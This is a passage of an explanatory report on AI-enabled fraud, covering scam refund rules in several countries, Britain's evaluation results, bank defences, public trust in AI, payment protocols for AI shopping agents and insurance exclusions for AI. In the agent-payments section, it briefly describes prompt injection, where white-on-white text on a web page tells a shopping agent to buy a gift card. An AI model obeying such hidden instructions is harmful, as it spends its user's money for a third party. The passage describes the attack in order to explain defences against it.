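A bank usually refunds a customer whose card details were stolen, but it often refuses a customer who was tricked into sending money by a scammer using a cloned voice. Britain began requiring banks to refund most of these customers in October 2024, and the value of such scams then fell by about a fifth. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have chosen narrower rules, and the United States has no equivalent. Banks are buying more AI to catch fraud, but the spending is probably too small and too specialised to matter much to the makers of frontier AI.

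### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Who bears a loss depends largely on who told the bank to pay. If a thief uses a stolen password, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank bears most or all of the loss. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits the customer's share to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days. A mother who sends bail money after hearing her son's cloned voice gives the instruction herself, so the payment is authorised and the bank has only done what she asked. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud.

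Whether a US scam victim is entitled to a refund can depend on who makes the transfer. If a swindler posing as the bank's security team gets a customer to read out a login code and then makes the transfer himself, US regulators treat the payment as unauthorised, but if he persuades the customer to make it, the customer usually has no right to a refund. AI helps scammers most with persuasion, so it probably pushes fraud towards the payments with the weakest protection, where r in the decision rule is lowest.

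The table gives the usual legal position for three versions of the same theft.

| Place | Thief uses a stolen login | Victim pays a fake bank employee | Victim pays a fake relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | Refund | Refund up to £85,000 | Refund up to £85,000 |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | Refund if the bank or phone company failed in a duty | No refund rule | No refund rule |
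| Australia, from March 2027 | Refund | Compensation if a bank, phone company or platform failed in a duty | Same |
| European Union, from about 2028 | Refund | Full refund after a police report | Refund if the bank's defences were inadequate |
| United States | Refund, usually of all but $50 | No general right | No general right |

### How the new rules work

The British rule splits the cost of a refund equally between the victim's bank and the bank that received the money. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days. It can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a victim's own accounts.

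Singapore's framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and covers only phishing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) describes a fixed order for assigning losses. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, the phone company pays if it failed but the bank did not, and the customer pays if neither failed. The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves. Victor Lye, a member of parliament, said in a debate that scams using such transfers had risen in recent months, according to CNA's *Victor Lye on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026).

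Australia puts anti-scam duties on banks, phone companies and large digital platforms. Most begin on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the country's financial regulator. A firm that breaks them could face a penalty of up to A$50 million and lawsuits from victims. Draft rules from May 2026 would also require automatic refunds of verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

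The EU's negotiators agreed on a payment services regulation in November 2025. Banks will have to refund a customer deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank, as long as the customer tells the bank and the police. Platforms that ignore a warning about fraudulent content will have to repay the banks for the resulting refunds, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) interprets the text as also making banks liable for other payments that customers were tricked into making, if the banks' defences were inadequate. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 5 May 2026. It will apply about 21 months after publication, so probably not before 2028.

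American firms refund some victims voluntarily. They reimbursed 31.2% of scam losses, according to the survey Randall reports, compared with 38.9% in Canada. Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three banks over fraud in December 2024, then dropped the case in March 2025.

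None of these schemes requires payment from the company whose AI model wrote the message or copied the voice. They give banks, phone companies and platforms a reason to fight fraud, but do not directly make AI more expensive to offer.

### What happened in Britain

Britain has the only scheme with measured results. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the scheme's rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The study compared the year after October 2024 with the last nine months of 2023 and found that the value of scams over Faster Payments, the main system for bank transfers, fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Together, these changes cut unrefunded losses by about 40%.

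Neither fear of fraud nor the new checks visibly slowed payments. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, while total losses fell by 21%, which implies that people sent roughly a fifth more money.

Firms with the most to lose under the rule improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better in the next. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. But one firm told the evaluators that the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive, after which it added machine-learning models, payment holds and new warnings.

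The fall is weakest as evidence about the scams in which AI seems to matter most, because the evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams, which account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, can take 18 months on average to come to light. Some scammers also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and estimated losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million, although the cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rule.

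Refunds are not the only way to reduce losses, either, since Australia's fell before the country had any compulsory scheme.

### Carelessness and the cost to small firms

Banks have long argued that people who expect a refund will take less care, and that some will invent claims. When Australia published its draft rules, its banking association urged the government to make the country "less, not more attractive" to scammers (ABA (2026)).

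The British figures show little sign of either problem. Firms refused 3% of claims for lack of care in the scheme's first 18 months, and only 2% in early 2026, according to the regulator's data (PSR (2026)). They rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had made the scam up. Refusals are an imperfect measure, though, since firms told Frontier Economics that suspected carelessness was hard to prove. A better reason to doubt that refunds have made customers careless is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people cannot rely on a refund they don't know about. The objection will be better tested as awareness spreads. The number of small scams did rise in the spring and summer of 2025, which would fit either growing carelessness or scammers turning to payments that banks check less.

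False claims also occur where no rule requires refunds for scams. In the United States they made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about double their share a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026).

The objection about small firms is stronger. British firms paid the same total in refunds as before, because a higher refund rate offset the fall in fraud, but they spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention, claims and paperwork. For most firms, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. A rise that large would take about a fifteenth of the profit of a bank with a 40% profit margin, and half the profit of a young payment company with a 5% margin. The evaluators found no evidence that firms had left the market because of the rule, but they looked at only one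 year.

The evaluators' central estimate is that the benefits exceeded the costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. The result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million if the rule caused all the extra fraud on foreign transfers and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others. The evaluators think even this is too pessimistic, because AI would probably have made fraud grow without the rule.

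### Defences and their price

The cheapest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call back on a number already on file. A call that takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour costs $5. For a $50,000 payment, that is worthwhile if more than one such request in 10,000 is fraudulent. A call from Arup's Hong Kong office to its finance chief in London might have saved the firm $25 million. Call-backs work less well when a bank is trying to reach a customer, because many people now ignore calls from numbers they don't recognise.

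Payment delays give victims time to think and banks time to check. This matters because stolen money is hard to recover, and British banks got back only 16% of the value of eligible claims. Since late October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. The regulator had estimated that delays and extra steps would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year.

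Identity checks and account freezes burden some people more than others. About 56% of the North American firms in Randall's report said their defences had driven more customers away. In September 2026 Singapore's parliament gave police the power to make banks and phone companies share information and disable scam accounts. Members worried that innocent people would lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

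Voice recognition is the one defence that AI has directly undermined. Some banks let customers identify themselves on the phone by speaking a set phrase. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice. A voiceprint can now serve as at best one check among several, and banks that stop relying on it must return to codes and security questions. These checks take longer, and thieves can sometimes buy or guess the answers.

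Provenance marks work more like the signatures on email. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and any edits to it, and the viewer's software checks the signature. The marks can help a newspaper prove that its photograph is real. They would not have helped the mother, because an ordinary phone call carries no such record and a swindler would not attach one. Many genuine files also lack a mark, so a missing mark does not prove that a file is fake.

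### The American ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they already did for recorded messages. A few weeks earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary election. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

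The ruling lets state prosecutors and recipients sue over the call itself, without proving fraud. It probably deters few professional swindlers, who are already breaking more serious laws and seldom pay the FCC's fines. But it does restrict honest companies. A clinic needs its patients' consent to have an AI system phone them, while a receptionist making the same call by hand usually does not. The government has thus limited a use of AI partly because of deception, though the limit is narrow, since companies can still use AI to answer incoming calls.

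### The $5.47 estimate

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-detection tools, estimates that each dollar of fraud costs American financial firms $5.47. It surveyed 319 fraud specialists, 251 of them in the United States. The other $4.47 covers costs such as fines, fees and investigations, according to an account of an earlier edition of the study, National Mortgage Professional's *Every Dollar A Fraudster Makes, A Financial Firm Loses $4.41*.

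The figure may be too high for reasons besides the company's interest in selling its products. In the previous year's survey, only 45% of firms tracked fraud by both payment method and channel. A firm that misses some of its losses but counts its whole fraud department will report too high a ratio. The ratio can also rise when defences work. A bank that loses $1 million and spends $4.47 million on the consequences has a ratio of 5.47. If it halves its losses but spends the same amount on the consequences, the ratio rises to 9.94, although the bank is better off.

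The trend is also less alarming than the rise from $4.00 in 2021 suggests. Each dollar lost to fraud cost $5.75 in 2025, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America's Financial Institutions $5* (2025). That is about 5% less than a year earlier, if the two surveys are comparable.

### Does fraud increase demand for AI?

Fraud is leading banks to buy more AI. In the 2026 LexisNexis survey, about 56% of firms used AI against fake identities and account theft, and 48% used it against scams. In Britain, 12 of the 23 firms that supplied data had turned to outside providers for help with payments that customers were tricked into making. One founder of a fraud-technology company said start-ups cited the refund rule in their pitches to investors. Singapore will begin a study in early 2027 for an AI system to spot scams across all its banks (Zaidi 2026, *Singapore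 working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*).

Much of this spending would have happened anyway. British firms mostly said the refund rule had brought forward investments they were already planning. American banks are also fighting older kinds of fraud, and the Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) found fraud had hit cheques and debit cards hardest.

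British firms' extra spending on prevention under the refund rule came to between £31 million and £42 million a year, which is small compared with what AI companies could lose if users left. Even if all of it had gone on AI, the upper figure is about what 230,000 people, or roughly one British adult in 240, would pay for a $20 monthly subscription. Firms also spend money on fraud prevention for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the total that could offset lost subscriptions is larger. But the systems that score payments are mostly specialised models trained on transaction records, so buying them brings little revenue to companies that sell frontier AI.

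Fraud is also holding back one use of frontier AI. In November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, told consumers not to give AI agents the logins to their financial accounts, because the safeguards were still too weak (Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). American rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer the login, but it is unclear how they apply when the payer is software. Singapore's central bank plans a common "know your agent" system that would let banks check an agent's identity and its authority to act. Until such a system exists, customers who follow Chia's advice cannot let an agent log in and pay their bills.

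## Public trust in AI and use of it, 2023 to 2026

Americans became warier of AI between 2025 and 2026, yet more of them used it. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and the share of employees who use AI every day rose from 10% to 16% in a year. These figures show no sign that fraud has slowed the spread of AI as a whole. It may slow the adoption of AI agents in particular, because many people who let AI draft a letter will not let it handle their money.

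### More users, less goodwill

More than a billion people use AI worldwide. The most detailed records are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on 5,119 adults, found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The 2024 figure was 33%, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The true growth may be larger because Pew changed its question. The old one asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried one once and gave up.

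The workplace figures come from the polling company Gallup. Those for August 2026 are from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and those for a year earlier are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Gallup also polls Americans on their opinion of AI every year with Bentley University, and reports the results in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
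| Adults who use chatbots (Pew) | n/a | 33% | n/a | 49% |
| Adults who use ChatGPT (Pew) | under 22% | n/a | 34% | 44% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | n/a | n/a | 45% | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | n/a | n/a | 10% | 16% |
| Adults who think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | n/a | 31% | 39% |
| Adults who trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | n/a | n/a | 31% | 27% |

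Public opinion of AI improved from 2023 to 2025 and then worsened, while use rose throughout. Fraud is an unlikely cause of the decline, because losses reported to the FBI grew by a third in 2024, when Americans' opinion of AI was improving. Concern about jobs is a more likely cause, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026.

Distrust and use of AI have risen together most clearly among young adults. Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in any other age group. But 47% of this age group told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The share who trust businesses with AI fell from 30% to 20% in the last year.

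The level of distrust depends heavily on the wording of the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited respondents at random, all of which found more critics than supporters. Only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, but Gallup also let people answer that the two were equal. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected more good and 55% more harm. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when the question described AI as "computer programs".

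Other countries show much the same pattern. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares surveys in 17 countries from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and about two years later. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on AI fell in most of the countries. In Brazil, the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from half to 75%. Across all 47 countries in the second survey, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The communications firm Edelman's yearly trust survey, which Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, found that trust in technology companies fell three percentage points worldwide going into 2026, though that question covers far more than AI.

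All this resembles what happened to email, which many people trusted less because of spam and went on using.

### What firms planned and what they did

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. These firms accounted for 32% of employment because larger firms use AI more. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share of firms had reached a quarter. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau then changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

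The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. Their answers give a rough idea of how fast AI would have spread without bad surprises. If a wave of fraud had frightened firms off, fewer would have adopted AI than had planned to. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government paper described by TechInformed (2026). Firms fell short of their plans in 2023, when the share using AI grew by 14% and they had expected it to grow by more than a quarter.

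The test would miss firms that already feared fraud, because they would never have planned to adopt AI and their absence would not count as a shortfall.

As far as surveys have asked, firms' reasons for not using AI have little to do with crime. Census Bureau researchers found in 2024 that the most common reason firms gave for having no plans to use AI was that it did not suit the business. Workers in finance, the industry that fraudsters target most, are among the most willing to use AI. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found that 43% of financial services employees embraced AI at work and 25% rejected it. Only technology had a wider gap. In transport, 20% embraced AI and 35% rejected it. Gallup likewise found daily use highest in technology (44%) and second highest in finance (29%). The comparison shows that exposure to fraud is no great obstacle to using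 AI, though it may still have some effect, since most finance workers sit at desks, where AI is useful, and some use it to catch fraudsters.

### Where fraud ranks among the reasons for not using AI

Pew asked American adults who never use chatbots, 51% of the total, about five possible reasons. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about how their personal information would be used, and 45% distrust of the answers. Twenty-nine percent said they did not know how to use one, and 3% feared that others would judge them.

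The list of options did not include fraud, cost or jobs. Someone afraid of being defrauded through a chatbot would probably have chosen personal information, the nearest option. The 54% of non-users who chose it, or about 27% of all adults, are a generous upper limit on the share whom fear of fraud could be keeping away, because many of them must have been thinking of advertisers, employers or the AI companies. About two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

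Gallup's polling of employees helps show how much such worries matter. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* compares people who never use the AI tools their employers provide with people who use them only occasionally.

| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
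| Ethical opposition to AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| AI cannot help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |

Worry about security is common among both users and non-users of AI, so it does little to explain who uses it. The two groups differ much more in their views on ethics and usefulness. When Gallup asked non-users for their main reason in another question, 8% said they felt unsafe using AI tools and 16% said they had no access to them.

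Horrigan estimated that reassuring the worried 75% of internet users would have raised online shopping by seven percentage points. In Pew's 2026 survey, about 70% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. If reassuring them raised chatbot use at the same rate, it would be six or seven points higher. Chatbot use rose by 16 points in the 18 months to February 2026, so the worry would have delayed growth by about seven months. The analogy is loose because people can use a chatbot without entering a card number. Fraud is also only part of the worry about personal information, so the delay it causes must be shorter, perhaps a matter of weeks.

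### How an AI agent pays

Shopping agents, unlike chatbots, can spread only if people let them spend money. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $120. In the simplest arrangement, the agent types the shopper's card number into the checkout page, and neither the shop nor the bank can tell whether the buyer is a person, the shopper's agent, or a thief's program using a stolen card.

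Visa and Mastercard each announced a safer way for AI agents to pay in April 2025. The shopper registers a card with the agent, and the card network issues a token, which is a substitute number tied to that agent. The token can have limits, such as a maximum price. The agent chooses a product and gives the shop the token. The network matches the token to the real card, and the issuing bank checks the limits and approves the payment. A thief who steals the token from the shop cannot spend it elsewhere.

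One way criminals can attack a purchase made by an AI agent is to pose as the agent. Shops have long blocked automated visitors, many of which are testing stolen cards, but some are now AI agents shopping for customers. To help shops tell them apart, Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Approved agents sign their requests, much as mail servers sign email under DKIM.

Criminals can also give a shopping agent orders, for example by hiding an instruction to buy a gift card as well in white text on a white web page. The agent's language model receives both the shopper's request and the page's contents as text, and may follow the hidden instruction. A price limit on the payment token caps the loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a record of what the agent may buy, signed by the shopper, so that a bank can later compare the purchase with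 the request.

Signatures and spending limits do little to stop a fake shop. The agent is genuine, the shopper did ask for shoes, and the price is under $120. The technology can prove who is paying but not that the seller is honest, a limitation similar to that of phone call authentication. The agents in the *ScamWorld* experiment fell for such sites.

### Who bears the loss

Legislators wrote the American rules on disputed payments with people in mind, and the rules fit some cases involving software badly.

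| What went wrong | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| A thief's program poses as the agent and uses a stolen card | The seller or the bank that issued the card, because the cardholder authorised nothing |
| The agent orders from a fake shop and nothing arrives | The fake shop's bank, if the shop has vanished, because cardholders can dispute goods that never came |
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Unclear, because the shopper authorised the agent but not the purchase |
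| The agent orders the wrong thing from an honest shop | The shopper, unless the shop takes it back |

In the first two rows, the shopper is about as safe as a web shopper was in 2005, with r, the refunded share in the decision rule, close to 1. Bank transfers are much riskier, because a customer who has given an agent the account login could lose the whole balance. The Singaporean warning against sharing the login therefore makes sense even for someone who is happy to let an agent buy shoes.

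The rule also shows how fraud could limit what people let agents do without reducing the number of people who use them. Suppose an agent saves a shopper 15 minutes, worth $5, on any purchase, and one purchase in 1,000 ends in fraud with no refund. The expected loss on a $100 pair of shoes is 10 cents, so the agent is worth using. At $5,000, the expected loss equals the $5 saved. A shopper who *believes* the risk is one in 50 will stop at $250. A 90% refund raises both limits tenfold, to $50,000 and $2,500. The time saved is worth $5 at any price, so even a small, constant risk of fraud rules out the largest payments first.

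An AI agent's mistakes have the same effect as fraud. An agent that books a $2,000 flight for the wrong day costs its owner as much as one that pays $2,000 to a fraudster.

### Is fraud keeping AI to small tasks?

Experian's 2026 survey fits this pattern. Apetrei reports that 31% of consumers had used AI tools for online shopping and transactions, and another 23% would consider it. But only 21% were comfortable relying on AI for travel purchases, and only 17% for decisions about financial services. More than half were concerned about AI-enabled scams. Experian profits from this concern because it sells fraud-prevention services, including a recently launched one that verifies AI agents.

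The drop from 31% to 17% is also less meaningful than it looks. The first figure counts people who have tried something, which may include asking a chatbot to compare two products, while the second counts those who feel comfortable. Many people do things that make them uncomfortable, as most online shoppers did in 2007.

People are also cautious about AI in settings that don't involve fraud. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Many accepted it for translation and administrative work, but largely wanted a person to review its work. If Americans want a human to check a diagnosis, they would probably want one to check a mortgage application even if there were no fraud. Fear of error and wanting someone to hold responsible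 could account for most of what Experian found.

However, the adoption figures cannot rule out an effect of fraud on agents. Pew and Gallup count a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same way as one who lets an agent run the household budget. If every agent lost its access to payments, the 49% and the 53% would hardly change, because most people use AI to search for information and do tasks at work. AI companies would lose revenue that they hope to earn later.

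The evidence suggests that fraud has had little effect on whether people use AI, but it leaves open how far fraud limits what they let AI do. For now, people's caution about letting AI handle money seems to come more from concern about mistakes than about fraud, if only because most users have seen a chatbot get something wrong and few have seen one defrauded.

Card networks and banks hold records that could show whether fear of fraud or fear of mistakes limits how much people let AI agents spend. If fear of fraud sets the limit, people should let agents spend more by credit card, where they can usually get their money back, than by bank transfer. A new promise to refund fraud, but not mistakes, should also raise the average agent payment, but it would change little if people mainly fear mistakes. Daily counts of agent payments would show whether use dips after a well-publicised theft and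 how soon it recovers, as the Dutch debit card records did for skimming.

A better survey would list fraud as a reason for not using AI for only a random half of respondents. If the people who chose fraud would otherwise have chosen "personal information", fraud would be part of a worry that Pew already measures. Pollsters would also need to survey the same people a year later to learn whether those who had lost money to an AI agent had stopped using it or only lowered its spending limit.

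## Insurance against AI losses, 2025 to 2026

Firms can still insure against AI-enabled fraud. That cover was cheap in 2026, although most policies pay only part of a large loss. It has become harder for firms to insure against harm their own AI does to others. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding such harm from ordinary liability policies, but nobody knows how many use it. The wording mainly addresses fears about copyright, injury and faulty output. There is little sign that a lack of cover has delayed AI projects.

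### When a swindler deceives an employee

A firm that sends money to someone impersonating its chief executive can claim on a crime policy, which covers theft, or on a cyber policy. Ordinary theft wording may not cover the loss, because the employee was authorized to make the payment. Insurers therefore sell separate cover for social engineering (tricking a person rather than breaking into a machine), usually as an add-on with its own sublimit.

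The example policy that GAO published in 2021 set that sublimit at $250,000. Insurance Journal reported that email frauds ending in a transfer caused clients of the cyber insurer Coalition an average initial loss of $185,000 in 2024, so a $250,000 cap would cover most of them in full. It would have covered 1% of the $25 million that Arup lost.

Some insurers also pay only if the employee first checked the request, for example by calling a number already on file. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a new employee who changed a supplier's bank details because of an email, without phoning the supplier. The firm lost more than $100,000 and recovered nothing from the bank or the supplier. A cybercrime add-on to its cyber policy reimbursed the loss, but a policy that required a call-back might have paid nothing.

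It is also unsettled whether AI-generated content, such as a cloned voice, counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several cyber insurers have clarified this in their own policies. Coalition added wording in 2024 that covers fraudulent instructions sent through deepfakes, and made it part of its standard policy in 2025, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. Later in 2025 it launched another add-on, which pays for the response when someone uses AI to impersonate the insured firm.

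These two kinds of cover pay for different losses. If a clerk sends $400,000 to a fraudster who has cloned the finance chief's voice, the response add-on might pay for investigators and public relations, but the stolen money falls under the social engineering cover. With a $250,000 sublimit on that cover, the firm would lose the other $150,000.

Chubb says its cyber policies cover AI-related incidents like any others, and advises buyers to look carefully at AI add-ons and sublimits. Chubb competes with the insurers that sell those add-ons, but the advice is sensible because a policy that lists some AI losses may give the insurer a reason to refuse others.

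### What the claims show

Deception causes many cyber claims, but insurers seldom record whether AI played a part. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that email compromise and transfer fraud made up 58% of Coalition's claims in 2025. Insurance Journal gives a similar figure, 60%, for email compromise in 2024. The average claim across all types fell 19% to $116,000. If AI had made deception much more profitable, both deception's share of claims and the average claim would probably have risen. But the overall claims rate rose to 1.54%, so the number of successful deceptions may have grown too.

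The firm NetDiligence sorted 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 by cause in its *Cyber Claims Study*. Ransomware accounted for 26% and business email compromise for 19%. The study had no category for AI. Claims handlers, like the victims who complain to the FBI, often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

Insurers' accounts of AI losses are mostly impressions. An underwriter at Markel told Dyson (2026) of S&P Global that AI had so far mainly brought more sophisticated phishing emails and deepfakes, and that the mass claims people feared had not really appeared. The reinsurer Swiss Re also found AI-related claims limited, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks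 multiply*). This result is consistent with a small number of claims, because each professional may have hundreds of clients and needs only one with a loss to answer yes.

### Cheap cover and a rising loss ratio

US cyber insurers recorded a 53% loss ratio in 2025, the first above 50% since the ransomware spike. AM Best blamed falling prices and a 30% rise in third-party claims, in which people sue the policyholder, often over leaked data.

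Falling prices could account for nearly all of the increase in the loss ratio. Excluding business that the insurer Beazley moved to the United States, total premiums were about flat at $7.1 billion, while the number of policies grew from 4.37 million to roughly 4.7 million. The average premium therefore fell by about 7%. If claims per policy had stayed the same, this drop alone would have raised the loss ratio from about 49% in 2024 to almost 53%.

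The cyber insurance market still favored buyers in 2026. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that worldwide cyber prices fell 4% in the third quarter, the 13th straight quarterly fall in the Marsh index. US prices were flat after a run of declines. Swiss Re expected worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion for the year. Premiums had grown by 5% a year since 2022 even as rates fell, so insurers were selling much more cover. The Markel underwriter called that cover "broader than ever".

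It is uncertain how long this will last. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* considers it more likely that prices will rise gradually than that insurers will keep undercharging, make losses and then raise prices sharply, as they did in 2021. It names AI as one reason attacks are becoming cheaper and more numerous.

Transfer fraud made up about 27% of Coalition's claims in 2025, so about 0.4% of its policyholders suffered a transfer fraud. By a rough calculation, at $185,000 each, these frauds cost about $770 per policy before any recoveries. If AI doubled their number, insurers would need at least another $770 per policy. *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives the average US premium for a primary cyber policy as $2,287, so that would be an increase of about a third. Keeping the same loss ratio would take an increase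 of nearly two-thirds.

The calculation combines figures from different years and insurers, and sublimits would reduce the cost. But even the larger increase is much smaller than the one in the hard market of 2020 to 2022, when prices more than doubled.

### The exclusions of January 2026

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain wrongs in its publicity, such as libel. Until recently the standard American wording did not mention AI, so insurers might have to pay for harm done by an AI system without having included that risk in the premium. The insurance industry calls this "silent AI".

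The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most American insurers base these policies. It published AI exclusions in July 2025, with an edition date of January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
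| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The phrase "arising out of" may matter more than the definition, because it sets no minimum for AI's role. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a researcher told Rosanes that if a builder used AI for a single estimate, the exclusion might apply to a later claim about the whole job.

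W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, this definition could include a spam filter. Jones Day, a law firm advising policyholders, notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, so an insurer might not win on the literal reading.

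### How many insurers use them

American insurers generally file new policy forms with state regulators before using them. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The number of insurers must be far smaller, because a company that files one form in every state creates about 50 records. If every filing were nationwide, the records would come from only about 80 filings.

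Seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI exclusion filings in an analysis of early 2026, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy reaches its limit.

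An exclusion "in force" is one that the insurer may attach to a policy. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might use only for its riskiest clients, or never. AIG was among the large insurers that sought approval to limit AI claims (Ross 2026, S&P Global), but it told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being, according to the blog Smart Insurance AI (2026). In July 2026, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

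A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures AI risks, expected 95% of insurers to adopt Verisk's generative AI exclusions immediately (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). But most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to a think-tank report covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

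Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to underwriters, is more pessimistic. She told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Both accounts could be true, since a minority of insurers can have many clients. The share of firms that have lost cover is unknown.

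### Brokers and lawyers

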